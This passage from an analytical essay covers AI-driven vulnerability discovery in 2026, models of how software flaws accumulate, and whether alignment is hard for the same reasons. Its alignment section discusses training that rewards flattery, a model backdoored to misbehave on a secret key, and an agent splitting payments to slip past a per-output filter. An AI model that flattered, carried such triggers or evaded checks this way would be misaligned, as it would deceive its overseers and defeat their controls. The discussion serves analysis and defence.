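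There is little evidence that such laws work. The European duties are too new to have produced any. In the 2000s, American states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when intruders had taken their data. The states acted in different years, so researchers could compare them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. That effect is small, but the laws only require companies to notify people after a breach.

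A recent British change in liability is a weak test of whether liability reduces fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund many victims who were tricked into sending money to a criminal. Losses from such scams rose by 19% in 2025, according to ThreatMark's *The Rising Toll* (2026), but the share that banks refunded hardly changed. This Week in Fintech reports that they refunded 61% of losses in 2025, and they had already refunded about the same share in 2023, mostly under a voluntary code. Many of these scams also start on social media or by phone, where a bank can do little. Legal theorists have long held that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, as Anderson and Moore note, and here that may be the platforms.

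Software makers can at least fix their own products. But the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties will not apply to products already on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. If Copeland learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its controllers already in European supermarkets, it has to tell the authorities within a day, but the Act won't require it to write a patch.

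## What happened when finding flaws became cheap?

Software makers can only patch flaws that somebody has found, and finding one used to take a skilled person days or months. In 2026, AI systems made it far less work within a few months. Old code, the companies behind it and the laws that bind them changed far less in that time, so the year comes close to an experiment that removes one obstacle to security and leaves the rest in place. The experiment is imperfect because the new tools also got enormous publicity, which gave some makers an extra reason to act.

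### A thousand runs at OpenBSD

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic didn't release it to the public. It gave selected companies and open-source developers early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other people had similar tools.

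*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection and gave Claude Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, and a final copy threw out trivial findings.

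One target was OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system whose flaws Ozment and Schechter had counted. About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old mistake in network code, added in 1998, that would have let a stranger crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so a few hundred dollars per finding is a fairer estimate of the cost.

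Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a free library that handles video for a large part of the internet, cost about $10,000. They turned up a 16-year-old flaw that years of fuzzing had missed. (Fuzzing means feeding a program millions of random inputs and waiting for it to crash.)

Anthropic published these results about models it sells. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch at the time, so outsiders couldn't check most of the claims. The prices cover only the model's work. People still had to confirm each finding, report it and repair the program, and that work had not become 1,000 times cheaper.

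### Firefox in April

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025, for a total of 258. According to a chart described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026), it fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains where the 423 bugs came from. Mythos found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third with Mythos, a third with other AI models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. Excluding the bugs Mozilla found with AI, about 78 remain, still more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Some of the outsiders presumably used AI too.

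Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a confined process with few privileges, so an attacker usually needs several flaws that work together to take over a computer. Mozilla also assumes that each flaw is exploitable and fixes it instead of testing whether it is, so some of the 180 may not be exploitable.

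More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla had already built software to remove duplicates and track each bug until it was fixed, so when it got access to Mythos it only had to swap in the new model. We don't know how many confirmed flaws were still unfixed at the end of April, because Mozilla published only the number it fixed.

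Researchers had sometimes escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with shared objects that its privileged code relied on, so Mozilla had made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing the cases one at a time. According to Mozilla's logs, the model tried this route many times and failed each time.

### Five thousand reports for volunteers

Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to each project's maintainers, who are often a few volunteers. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports and patched 629, or 12% of all those sent.

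Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck got a much lower figure from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that he set aside 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, leaving 5,276 findings he counted as valid. Of these, 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed. The magazine also says that less than 0.5% of everything found has been fixed. The correct share is 0.57%, and it is a share of all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody has checked.

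The ledger probably misses many fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixed entries in it in September, when Anthropic's total was 421. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, also by Garrity, found that it had shown only 27 in June, when Anthropic was citing 88 published advisories. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. So 12% is probably closer to the truth than 4%, although the 12% figure comes from Anthropic, whose programme is being assessed.

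The number of valid flaws is also doubtful. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report.

Many of the reports are also recent, which explains part of the backlog but not most of it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May. By late August the ledger held about 2,300 reported findings that Anthropic hadn't withdrawn. Even if all 629 patches were for those findings, maintainers had fixed only 27% of them more than two months later.

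Maintainers may be right not to hurry, because many of the flaws may be less severe than Claude's ratings suggest. Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. However, Anthropic's contractors gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 89% of the 198 reports they checked for the April announcement. Maintainers know better than contractors which parts of a program an attacker can reach, but they are also judging their own work and may underrate its flaws.

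The best record of what these reports are like comes from curl, a free program and library for transferring data that thousands of other products contain. In early November Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five to be low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about. The project had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which lowers the count. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labelled things as vulnerabilities far too readily.

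Someone had to read all 45 reports, though, and 41 described something worth fixing. Many came with a proposed patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Shostack + Friends Blog argues that if language models can be trusted to develop software, they ought to produce patches that work. In commercial software, customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The blog quotes Anthropic's explanation that those companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers.

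In May, Anthropic said the bottleneck was people's capacity to check flaws, report them, and design and distribute patches. In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month because the reports had crowded out all their other work. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

### Can the flaws run out?

The value of all this repair work depends on how many flaws there are. In 2014 Dan Geer, a veteran security researcher, asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one of six flaws in a program is real progress, but fixing one of 6,000 makes almost no difference. Schneier answered that year that flaws are plentiful but some are easier to find than others, so removing the easy ones still helps.

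Mozilla thinks vulnerabilities are sparse enough that defenders can finish finding them. Its chief technology officer for Firefox, Bobby Holley, said the new tools can cover "as far as we can tell, the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs", according to Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. He argues that Mythos found nothing a top human researcher couldn't have found, but found far more for the money. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that the bugs belong to categories that Google's researchers have been finding in browsers since 2014. If people and machines are finding bugs from the same limited set, and the machines are fast, the bugs should run out. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write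 patches and get them to users quickly.

We can estimate the stock of flaws with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search the same program independently. The first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists. The second team has then found m/n₁ of the first team's flaws. If it was equally likely to find each flaw in the program, it has found about the same share of all N flaws, so n₂/N ≈ m/n₁, which gives N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

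With invented lists of 100 and 80 flaws, everything depends on the overlap:

| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Not yet found |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 60 |
| 20 | 400 | 240 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,822 |

Anderson's model, in which Brian almost never finds Paddy's bug, belongs in the bottom row. Real overlaps seem to be larger. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 exploits for zero-days that their owners had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. The same year Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20% are rediscovered each year. If everyone else finds 100 flaws in a program in a year, the program has about 1,750 in total at a rate of 5.7%, or 500 to 670 at 15 to 20%. The two studies looked at different kinds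 of flaws, so both could be right, and a company with Mozilla's resources could hope to deal with either total.

Both rates come from a time when people did most of the searching. When finders use the same AI model, they tend to find the same flaws, which inflates m and makes the estimate of N too low. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, a model can recognise 200 of them, and each search with that model finds half of those 200. Two teams using the model will find 100 flaws each, with about 50 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 200, which leaves out the 800 flaws the model can't recognise.

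Anthropic's own data suggest that this overlap is large. More than a fifth of its ledger entries duplicated others, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it had to lower its November totals because many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. We can't estimate N from that figure because we don't know how many flaws other people had found in the same programs.

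A better model can also find flaws that the last one couldn't. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Two Firefox releases later, Mythos led to 271. Mozilla had improved its methods in between, so the increase wasn't due to the model alone, but anyone who had used the first search to estimate the total number of flaws would probably have guessed far too low.

The same thing happened with curl. In May, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that a Mythos scan had found only one vulnerability. That didn't mean curl had few left, because in October the project fixed 22 in a single release, including its first of high severity since 2023.

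### Firefox since April

If Firefox's flaws were running out, Mozilla should have had fewer to fix each month after April. Its published chart ends in April, so we have to rely on individual releases for later months. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Firefox 150 had fixed at least 316.

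The apparent fall of nearly half may only reflect Mozilla's faster releases. Firefox 159 came two weeks after Firefox 158, whereas new versions in the spring were about four weeks apart. At the October rate, Mozilla would fix about 330 flaws in four weeks. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that many recent releases have contained more security fixes. Mozilla's number of advisories would have risen anyway, because it now publishes one for each memory error it finds itself instead of grouping them under one CVE number. The comparison with Firefox 150 avoids that problem, since the 316 are individual bugs, but one release is a small sample.

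According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reported 41 of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, all of them high severity. This is awkward for Mozilla's claim, because Mozilla had by then been searching its own code for more than six months with some of the best tools available. Some of the 41 may have been in new code, and flaws can run out only if programmers stop adding new ones. Mozilla planned to deal with new code by scanning every change as programmers submit it.

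### How a flaw lasts twenty years

The bug reports that Mozilla made public include a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one. A few flaws this old are consistent with the finding that flaws decay with a half-life of a few years. If the half-life is 2.5 years, about 0.4% of flaws survive for 20 years, or eight half-lives, so a program that had 5,000 flaws in 2006 would still have about 20 of them 20 years later. In OpenBSD, where flaws seemed to last about ten years on average, nearly 7% would survive for 27 years. Very old flaws also get more attention than two-year-old ones, so they are a poor guide to the typical age of the flaws being found.

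The number of flaws in Firefox is harder to explain. If flaws have a half-life of 2.5 years and their total number is stable, programmers fix about 28% of them each year. Mozilla's 258 fixes in 2025 would then mean that Firefox had about 930 flaws. April's fixes and those in Firefox 159 add up to 590, which leaves about 340. The eight releases in between would have eliminated these by fixing only about 43 each, or about 60 each if programmers kept adding flaws at the 2025 rate. Yet in October Mozilla was still fixing flaws about as fast as in April.

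The more likely explanation is that older methods could not detect many flaws, so the half-life data omitted them and the actual flaws were more numerous and older than anyone had measured. A less likely explanation is that Mozilla now counts minor bugs it would once have ignored.

### What was holding security back

In Firefox, much of the difficulty that had looked intrinsic was the effort of searching for flaws. But Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can detect a bad memory access and settle whether it is a flaw. No such test exists for a wrong access rule, though the models do find some of these. Anthropic's list includes a way to become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in. Still, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. The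 other 67 include mistakes where a person has to decide what the program ought to do, and the dispute over severity shows how often people disagree about that.

Attackers haven't yet taken full advantage of how much easier it has become to find flaws. In a test without the browser's sandbox, Mythos turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. But in a podcast with Garrity, Bressers (2026) noted that the number of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year was no higher than a year before. This is weak evidence about the future, because few people had access to a model like Mythos in those months.

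But the risk from old installations has grown. Every patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues say that turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks and now takes much less. Owners therefore have less time to update, and some can't. A large American power company asked Stenberg to upgrade an old copy of curl's library it had found on a Windows computer. He had to refuse because another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. The predicted surge in discoveries of old flaws has arrived, but as of November there was no clear sign of the decline that should follow if a finite backlog were the main problem.

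The contrast between Firefox and the smaller projects fits the economic explanation best, though it isn't a controlled comparison, since Mozilla also had better reports and knew its own code. Mozilla could put 100 people on the problem. Most maintainers of free software are willing to fix flaws, but the companies that rely on their work rarely pay for it. Stenberg promised to keep supporting paying customers during curl's July break, so any business worried about a month without security fixes could have bought a contract, but none did.

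## How do the four causes combine?

Mozilla and curl both dealt with far more reports of flaws in 2026 than ever before. How much safer that makes their software depends on how fast they repair the flaws and how many new ones they add in the meantime. A small model can show how these rates interact and where each of the four causes affects them. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured all of them for any one program.

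### A stock that refills

Let *V* be the number of flaws in a program. Its programmers write *L* million new lines a year with *a* flaws in every million, so they add *aL* flaws a year. They also find and remove flaws at a rate *r*, which takes out *rV* a year. The stock therefore changes by

*dV/dt* = *aL* − *rV*

While *V* is small, programmers add more flaws than they remove. As flaws accumulate, programmers find and remove more of them, until removals equal additions and *V* settles at *aL/r*.

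Suppose *a* is 1,000, roughly Google's figure for the density of memory errors in Android's C and C++ code, and *L* is 2. If flaws have a half-life of 2.5 years, slightly shorter than the one measured in open-source projects, *r* is ln 2 / 2.5, or about 0.277. The stock then settles at about 7,200 flaws. Halving *a* or doubling *r* reduces it to about 3,600. If programmers stop adding flaws, the stock halves every 2.5 years, falling from 7,200 to about 450 in ten years.

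Real programs vary a lot. In 2004, Freedom to Tinker, a blog on technology and policy, used a rule of thumb of one serious flaw per 3,000 lines. That is a third of Google's density and would give 2,400 flaws. Removal rates differ too. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average flaw lasted 758 days in Chromium and 2,602 days in the encryption library OpenSSL. With the same *a* and *L*, those lifetimes would give stocks of about 4,100 and 14,200 flaws, even with equally careful programmers.

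Once the stock of flaws has settled, the programmers fix 2,000 a year however hard they search, because they can't keep removing more than they add. If they double *r*, fixes rise to 4,000 a year and then fall back towards 2,000 as the stock shrinks. So two makers could publish the same number of fixes every year even if one has 3,600 flaws and the other has 7,200.

In the model, the number of flaws never reaches zero while programmers keep adding new ones, although Mozilla hopes to finish finding Firefox's. To hold the number at ten, programmers would have to remove each new flaw within about two days on average, which in practice means checking code before it ships.

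### Where each cause acts

Intrinsic difficulty raises *a*, because programmers can't follow rules that nobody has worked out, and it lowers *r*, because the resulting flaws are hard to recognise. Weak incentives affect all three numbers, because a maker in a hurry writes more code with less care, then spends less on repairs once customers have paid. Old code is the stock that exists when somebody decides to do better, and it lowers *r* where maintainers are afraid to touch it. Attackers determine how much harm a given stock does, but they don't appear in the equation.

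If *r* rises or *L* falls, the stock can shrink even if programmers are no more careful. This may be what Shi and colleagues saw in OpenBSD and Firefox.

### Progress that victims can't see

An attacker, like Anderson's Paddy, needs to find only one flaw. If the probability of finding each flaw is 0.001 a year, the chance of missing all *V* flaws in a year is 0.999^*V*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999^*V*.

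| Change | Flaws | Attacker's yearly chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | 99.9% |
| *a* halved or *r* doubled | 3,600 | 97% |
| *a* halved and *r* doubled | 1,800 | 84% |
| No new flaws for ten years | 450 | 36% |

A maker that removed half the flaws in its program would have done very well, but its customers would still suffer a break-in in 97 years out of 100. The chance of a break-in every year for a decade is 99% with 7,200 flaws and 76% with 3,600, so persistent break-ins are weak evidence that nobody has made progress. They are good evidence against a very large improvement, though, because a program with 450 flaws would have only about one chance in 25,000 of such a run.

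The same arithmetic makes the test of taking one cause away unreliable. Halving *a* or doubling *r* alone lowers the attacker's chance by less than 3 percentage points, but doing both lowers it by 16. Someone who tried each remedy alone might conclude that neither was worth the money.

It also bears on Geer's question about whether flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one more flaw lowers the attacker's chance almost 900 times as much when there are 450 flaws as when there are 7,200. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) claims to have settled the question with a C program that contains 11 flaws and writes five more each time it runs. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws, with no upper limit. But the program only adds flaws at a steady rate and never repairs them, whereas Geer wanted to know how many flaws there are in software that people use and maintain.

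The time and money attackers need to find a flaw show progress sooner than break-ins do. In the model, an attacker takes about seven weeks to find a flaw when there are 7,200, 14 weeks when there are 3,600, and more than two years when there are 450. Real prices have risen similarly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, and people in the trade who attributed rising prices to the extra time and complexity of breaking hardened products. Richer buyers can also push prices up, so prices aren't a perfect measure of progress either.

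Counts of attacks can also hide progress because attackers change targets. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. In 2025, attacks on browsers fell to historic lows, while a record 48% of the exploited zero-days were in technology for businesses (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). Browsers probably got harder to attack, but the yearly totals don't show that improvement.

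Attackers can also undo progress by getting better at finding flaws. If new tools raised their chance of finding each flaw from 0.001 to 0.01 a year, the yearly chance of a break-in for the program with 450 flaws would rise from 36% to 99%.

### How the causes feed each other

Weak incentives now leave more flawed old code later. At the rates above, a start-up that wrote careless code for three years to win its market, then switched to methods that add no flaws, would have about 4,100 flaws on the day of the switch. Ten years later it would still have about 250, enough to give the attacker a 22% chance of success each year. If it lost interest in the product and stopped repairing it at the switch, all 4,100 would remain.

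Old code then makes safe designs more expensive, because they have to work with it. Vander Stoep explains that an operating system can't ban unsafe code, because it needs that code to connect to other languages and to hardware. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million and built tools to help Rust and C++ work together, but a smaller company might not do the same. The maker that wouldn't spend £3 million on a safer program to save £800,000 of its own losses would build it if starting without old code cut the price to £500,000. It would also build the £3 million version if it had to pay for its customers' losses.

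Attackers also give people a reason to fix things. Rescorla noted that many machines remain vulnerable for months after a patch comes out, but that owners patched faster when the Code Red worm was exploiting a flaw. The worm also helped push Microsoft into its 2002 security programme. In the model, attackers can therefore raise *r* as well as cause harm, and a product that nobody attacks may keep its flaws until somebody takes an interest in it.

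### What the model leaves out

Some flaws are easier to find than others. If a tenth of the 7,200 flaws each had a 0.0091 chance of being found in a year and the rest had a 0.0001 chance, the average would still be 0.001. Removing only the easy tenth would then cut the attacker's yearly chance of finding at least one flaw from 99.9% to 48%, although about 6,500 flaws would remain. A maker that fixes the flaws that are easiest to find can therefore reduce its risk by much more than the share of flaws it removes.

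Attackers often need more than one flaw. SecurityWeek reports that improved defences make it increasingly difficult to attack a modern phone with a single zero-day. If each of three barriers contains a third of the flaws and the attacker has to get through all three in the same year, the chance of success is 75% with 7,200 flaws, 34% with 3,600 and 0.3% with 450. With layered defences, removing flaws therefore leads to a noticeable drop in successful attacks much sooner, provided that the barriers fail independently. Layers also work much better when flaws are scarce, which supports Vander Stoep's point that a high density of flaws undermines an otherwise solid design.

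The removal rate probably isn't constant. If it were, people would find fewer flaws in an old release over time, but Rescorla saw no clear decline in discoveries for four releases, including Windows NT 4.0. He suggested that as a program becomes more widely used, more people might at first look for flaws in it. Reports did fall for OpenBSD, but the decline started later and was slower than Ozment first estimated in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005).

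The model also treats finding and fixing a flaw as one step, but the repair backlog of 2026 shows that they are separate. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses nearly the same equation for undiscovered flaws but adds a queue of known flaws, which staff can clear only at a limited rate. If the maker in the example above doubles its search but can repair only 2,500 flaws a year, reports start at 4,000 a year and the queue grows for two and a half years, to about 1,450 flaws. Staff clear the queue about seven years after the search doubles. They would never catch up if they could repair fewer than 2,000 flaws a year.

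Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through 260 connected systems. In his table for a network where a few hubs link most of the systems, the risk score was 0.83 with the connections weakened by 60% and 0.66 with repair capacity doubled. Doing both lowered it only slightly more, to 0.62. Yet he concluded that weakening the connections can work better than faster repair in this kind of network. The inputs were synthetic, so neither the scores nor his conclusion is strong evidence about real companies.

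Finally, attackers may attract more attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that draw more and more attackers until somebody patches them. In a simplified version, the number of attackers on each open flaw doubles every month, and makers patch half of the open flaws every month. After *n* months, one flaw in 2^*n* is still open, with 2^*n* times as many attackers as at the start. Each month therefore adds as much total harm as the one before, so the average harm per flaw has no upper limit. The few flaws that stay open longest can cause most of the damage, so a maker could suffer serious harm even if its average repair time is reasonably short.

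### Which cause dominates which flaw

Using a single *a* and a single *r* also ignores differences between kinds of flaw. The table gives a rough judgement for four kinds, including deceived users, where the weakness is more in people and procedures than in code.

| Type of flaw | Dominant cause | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Weak incentives | Android's memory flaws fell after Google chose safe languages for new code and left the old code in place |
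| Access-control mistakes | Intrinsic difficulty | The same code can be correct in a shop's catalogue and a flaw in its billing system |
| Unpatched devices | Old code still in use | WannaCry infected computers whose owners had had 59 days to install a patch |
| Deceived users | Adaptive attackers | Criminals turned to tricking British bank customers as cards became harder to copy |

The conclusion about memory errors applies best to new programs. A company that already has ten million lines of C has a much better excuse for its memory errors, because they are partly a problem of old code.

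The evidence on access control is the weakest. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw in Chromium. Memory flaws lasted 770 days on average, and a group that includes permission and authentication flaws lasted 736. So *r* seems to be about the same for both, and the difference is in *a*, which a safer language can bring close to zero only for memory errors. This evidence is indirect, and missing password checks belong with weak incentives anyway.

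Owners of unpatched devices aren't always at fault. According to AlgeriaTech, a regional news site, phone makers control when Android patches reach their customers, and buyers of cheaper phones can wait weeks or months. In such cases, weak incentives keep the old code in use.

Attackers who deceive people often don't need flaws in the software. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 22% of breaches began with stolen or misused credentials and 16% with phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files). The security company Mandiant put the corresponding shares at 16% and 14% of the incidents whose starting point it could identify. Reducing *V* to zero would have prevented few of these attacks.

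## Is alignment hard for the same technical reasons?

A company that starts from scratch can avoid old code, but not the technical difficulty of the work itself. Software is hard to secure for three technical reasons: nobody can write down everything a program must not do, no general method can check whether a program does any of those things, and parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Alignment has a version of each problem, but training a model differs enough from writing a program that some of them matter less.

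### Examples instead of rules

The energy company whose joint customers had separated needed a rule about who could see the new address. If it uses a language model to answer customers, it can train the model on examples of good and bad answers instead of writing a rule. The model may well keep the address secret even if no example mentioned a separated couple. But the company doesn't know what the model has learned. The model might refuse a direct request for the address and still give it to a caller who wants to check where the last bill went.

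Researchers call these two problems outer and inner alignment. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes the outer problem as defining a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output, and the inner problem as finding out whether the model really does what the judge would approve. Training makes the outer problem easier because examples can convey a rule that nobody could write out. It also creates the inner problem, which is only mild in ordinary programs because a programmer can read the rule in the code.

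The examples can also teach the wrong thing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that all the main training methods reward an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. For instance, if human raters prefer answers that agree with them, training rewards flattery along with accuracy. Alignment also has no obvious equivalent of "never write outside the buffer", a rule that means the same thing in every program.

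### What undecidability rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) tries to prove that nobody can guarantee control of an AI far more intelligent than people. The proof uses the construction behind Rice's theorem, with harm in place of printing a password. A checker that could always tell whether running a program would harm anyone could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

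The proof doesn't rule out showing that one particular system is safe. For any single program, either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "harmful" is right, and a developer might be able to find out which by proving it for that program.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal proofs work only for very restricted programs, while an AI that helps with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the world and be able to run any program. This is a reasonable practical worry, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. An operating system can run any program too, and the proof of the seL4 kernel holds whatever programs run on it. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that people use billions of unproven programs without catastrophe, and that computability theory can't determine whether superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense.

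Melo and colleagues restrict the question to models that always stop. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, and its developer can limit the number of pieces. A checker could then try every possible input, so the question is decidable, but there are far too many inputs to try in practice. They therefore suggest a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any that fail with a harmless stock reply. Every output is then certain to satisfy the judge, whatever the model does, but somebody still has to write the judge.

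Newer impossibility results have similar limits. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that no alignment technique can make every model easy to verify while preserving its abilities. Its proof uses a model specially built to misbehave only when it reads a secret key. If the key were a 128-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Somebody could build such a model deliberately, but there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce one.

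*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also cites Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system strong enough to reason about such an AI leaves some true statements unprovable. But mathematicians routinely prove useful things in such systems, and the safety of a given AI need not be among the unprovable statements.

Undecidability therefore gives little reason to think alignment is harder than software security. A better reason to expect trouble with proofs is that nobody chose a language model's billions of parameters one by one, whereas people wrote every line of seL4 for a purpose they could explain.

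### Fifty payments of £99

A filter that checks one output at a time can judge each one correctly and still miss harm that comes from several outputs combined. For example, a company might let its AI assistant spend up to £100 without asking and have a filter check each payment against that limit. If the assistant runs as an agent, meaning that a program calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task in steps, it could spend £4,950 in 50 payments of £99, and the filter would approve them all.

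Melo and colleagues warn that a model can lose its guarantee when someone puts it in a loop like this, partly because the loop may never end. They suggest a counter that forces the system to stop. That would limit the number of payments, but the filter would also have to add up their amounts. They also argue that developers could build safe systems from provably safe parts. This works for properties like memory safety, but not for staying within a spending limit or keeping a secret.

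### Nine thousand papers about a cat

Machine learning has its own lasting security problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs doctored to fool a model. Nicholas Carlini, who later co-wrote Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, described the problem to alignment researchers in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In one case, an image classifier recognised a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, it was 99% confident that the photograph showed guacamole.

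Altering an image to fool a model takes little work. Training repeatedly calculates how to adjust each of the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. An attacker uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the image's pixels and increase the error.

A simplified example shows why tiny changes can fool a classifier. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by either *w* or −*w* and adds up the results. If every number changes by a small amount *ε* in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √3,072 × *wε*, or 55*wε*. If an attacker chooses the directions so that none of the changes cancel out, the total moves by 3,072*wε*, about 55 times as much. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they too can cope with random noise and fail when someone chooses a change of the same size.

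The same calculation can be used to test defences quickly. Carlini said he could find out in two days whether a defence worked, whereas people had to look for the bugs in a compiled C++ program one at a time. Yet after ten years and more than 9,000 papers, he thought the field had made very limited progress. He demonstrated this on a defence from a leading security conference that classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. The paper's own attack should have lowered accuracy, but on a sample of images accuracy rose to 100%. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

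The leaderboard RobustBench records the best results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In its main test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| Defence from 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best by October 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
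| Best from 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 result was still in first place in April 2026, and the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026. Researchers may have moved on to language models, so the lack of newer entries doesn't prove that nobody could do better. Going from 0% to 74% is more progress than Carlini's summary suggests. But accuracy under attack rose by 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020, and by only 8 in the next four years.

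Perfect accuracy may be impossible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who hold first place, estimated from a small test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that people would level off at about 90%, because some attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits. The best model is therefore perhaps 16 points short of human performance, not just 26 points short of perfection. That estimate also implies that the benchmark's rule that a change this small never alters what a picture shows was wrong in about one case in ten, so even a task that Carlini thought any five-year-old could do had a specification problem. Bartoldson and colleagues also project that models would level off near 90%, but getting much closer to that level just by using bigger models and more data would be impractical.

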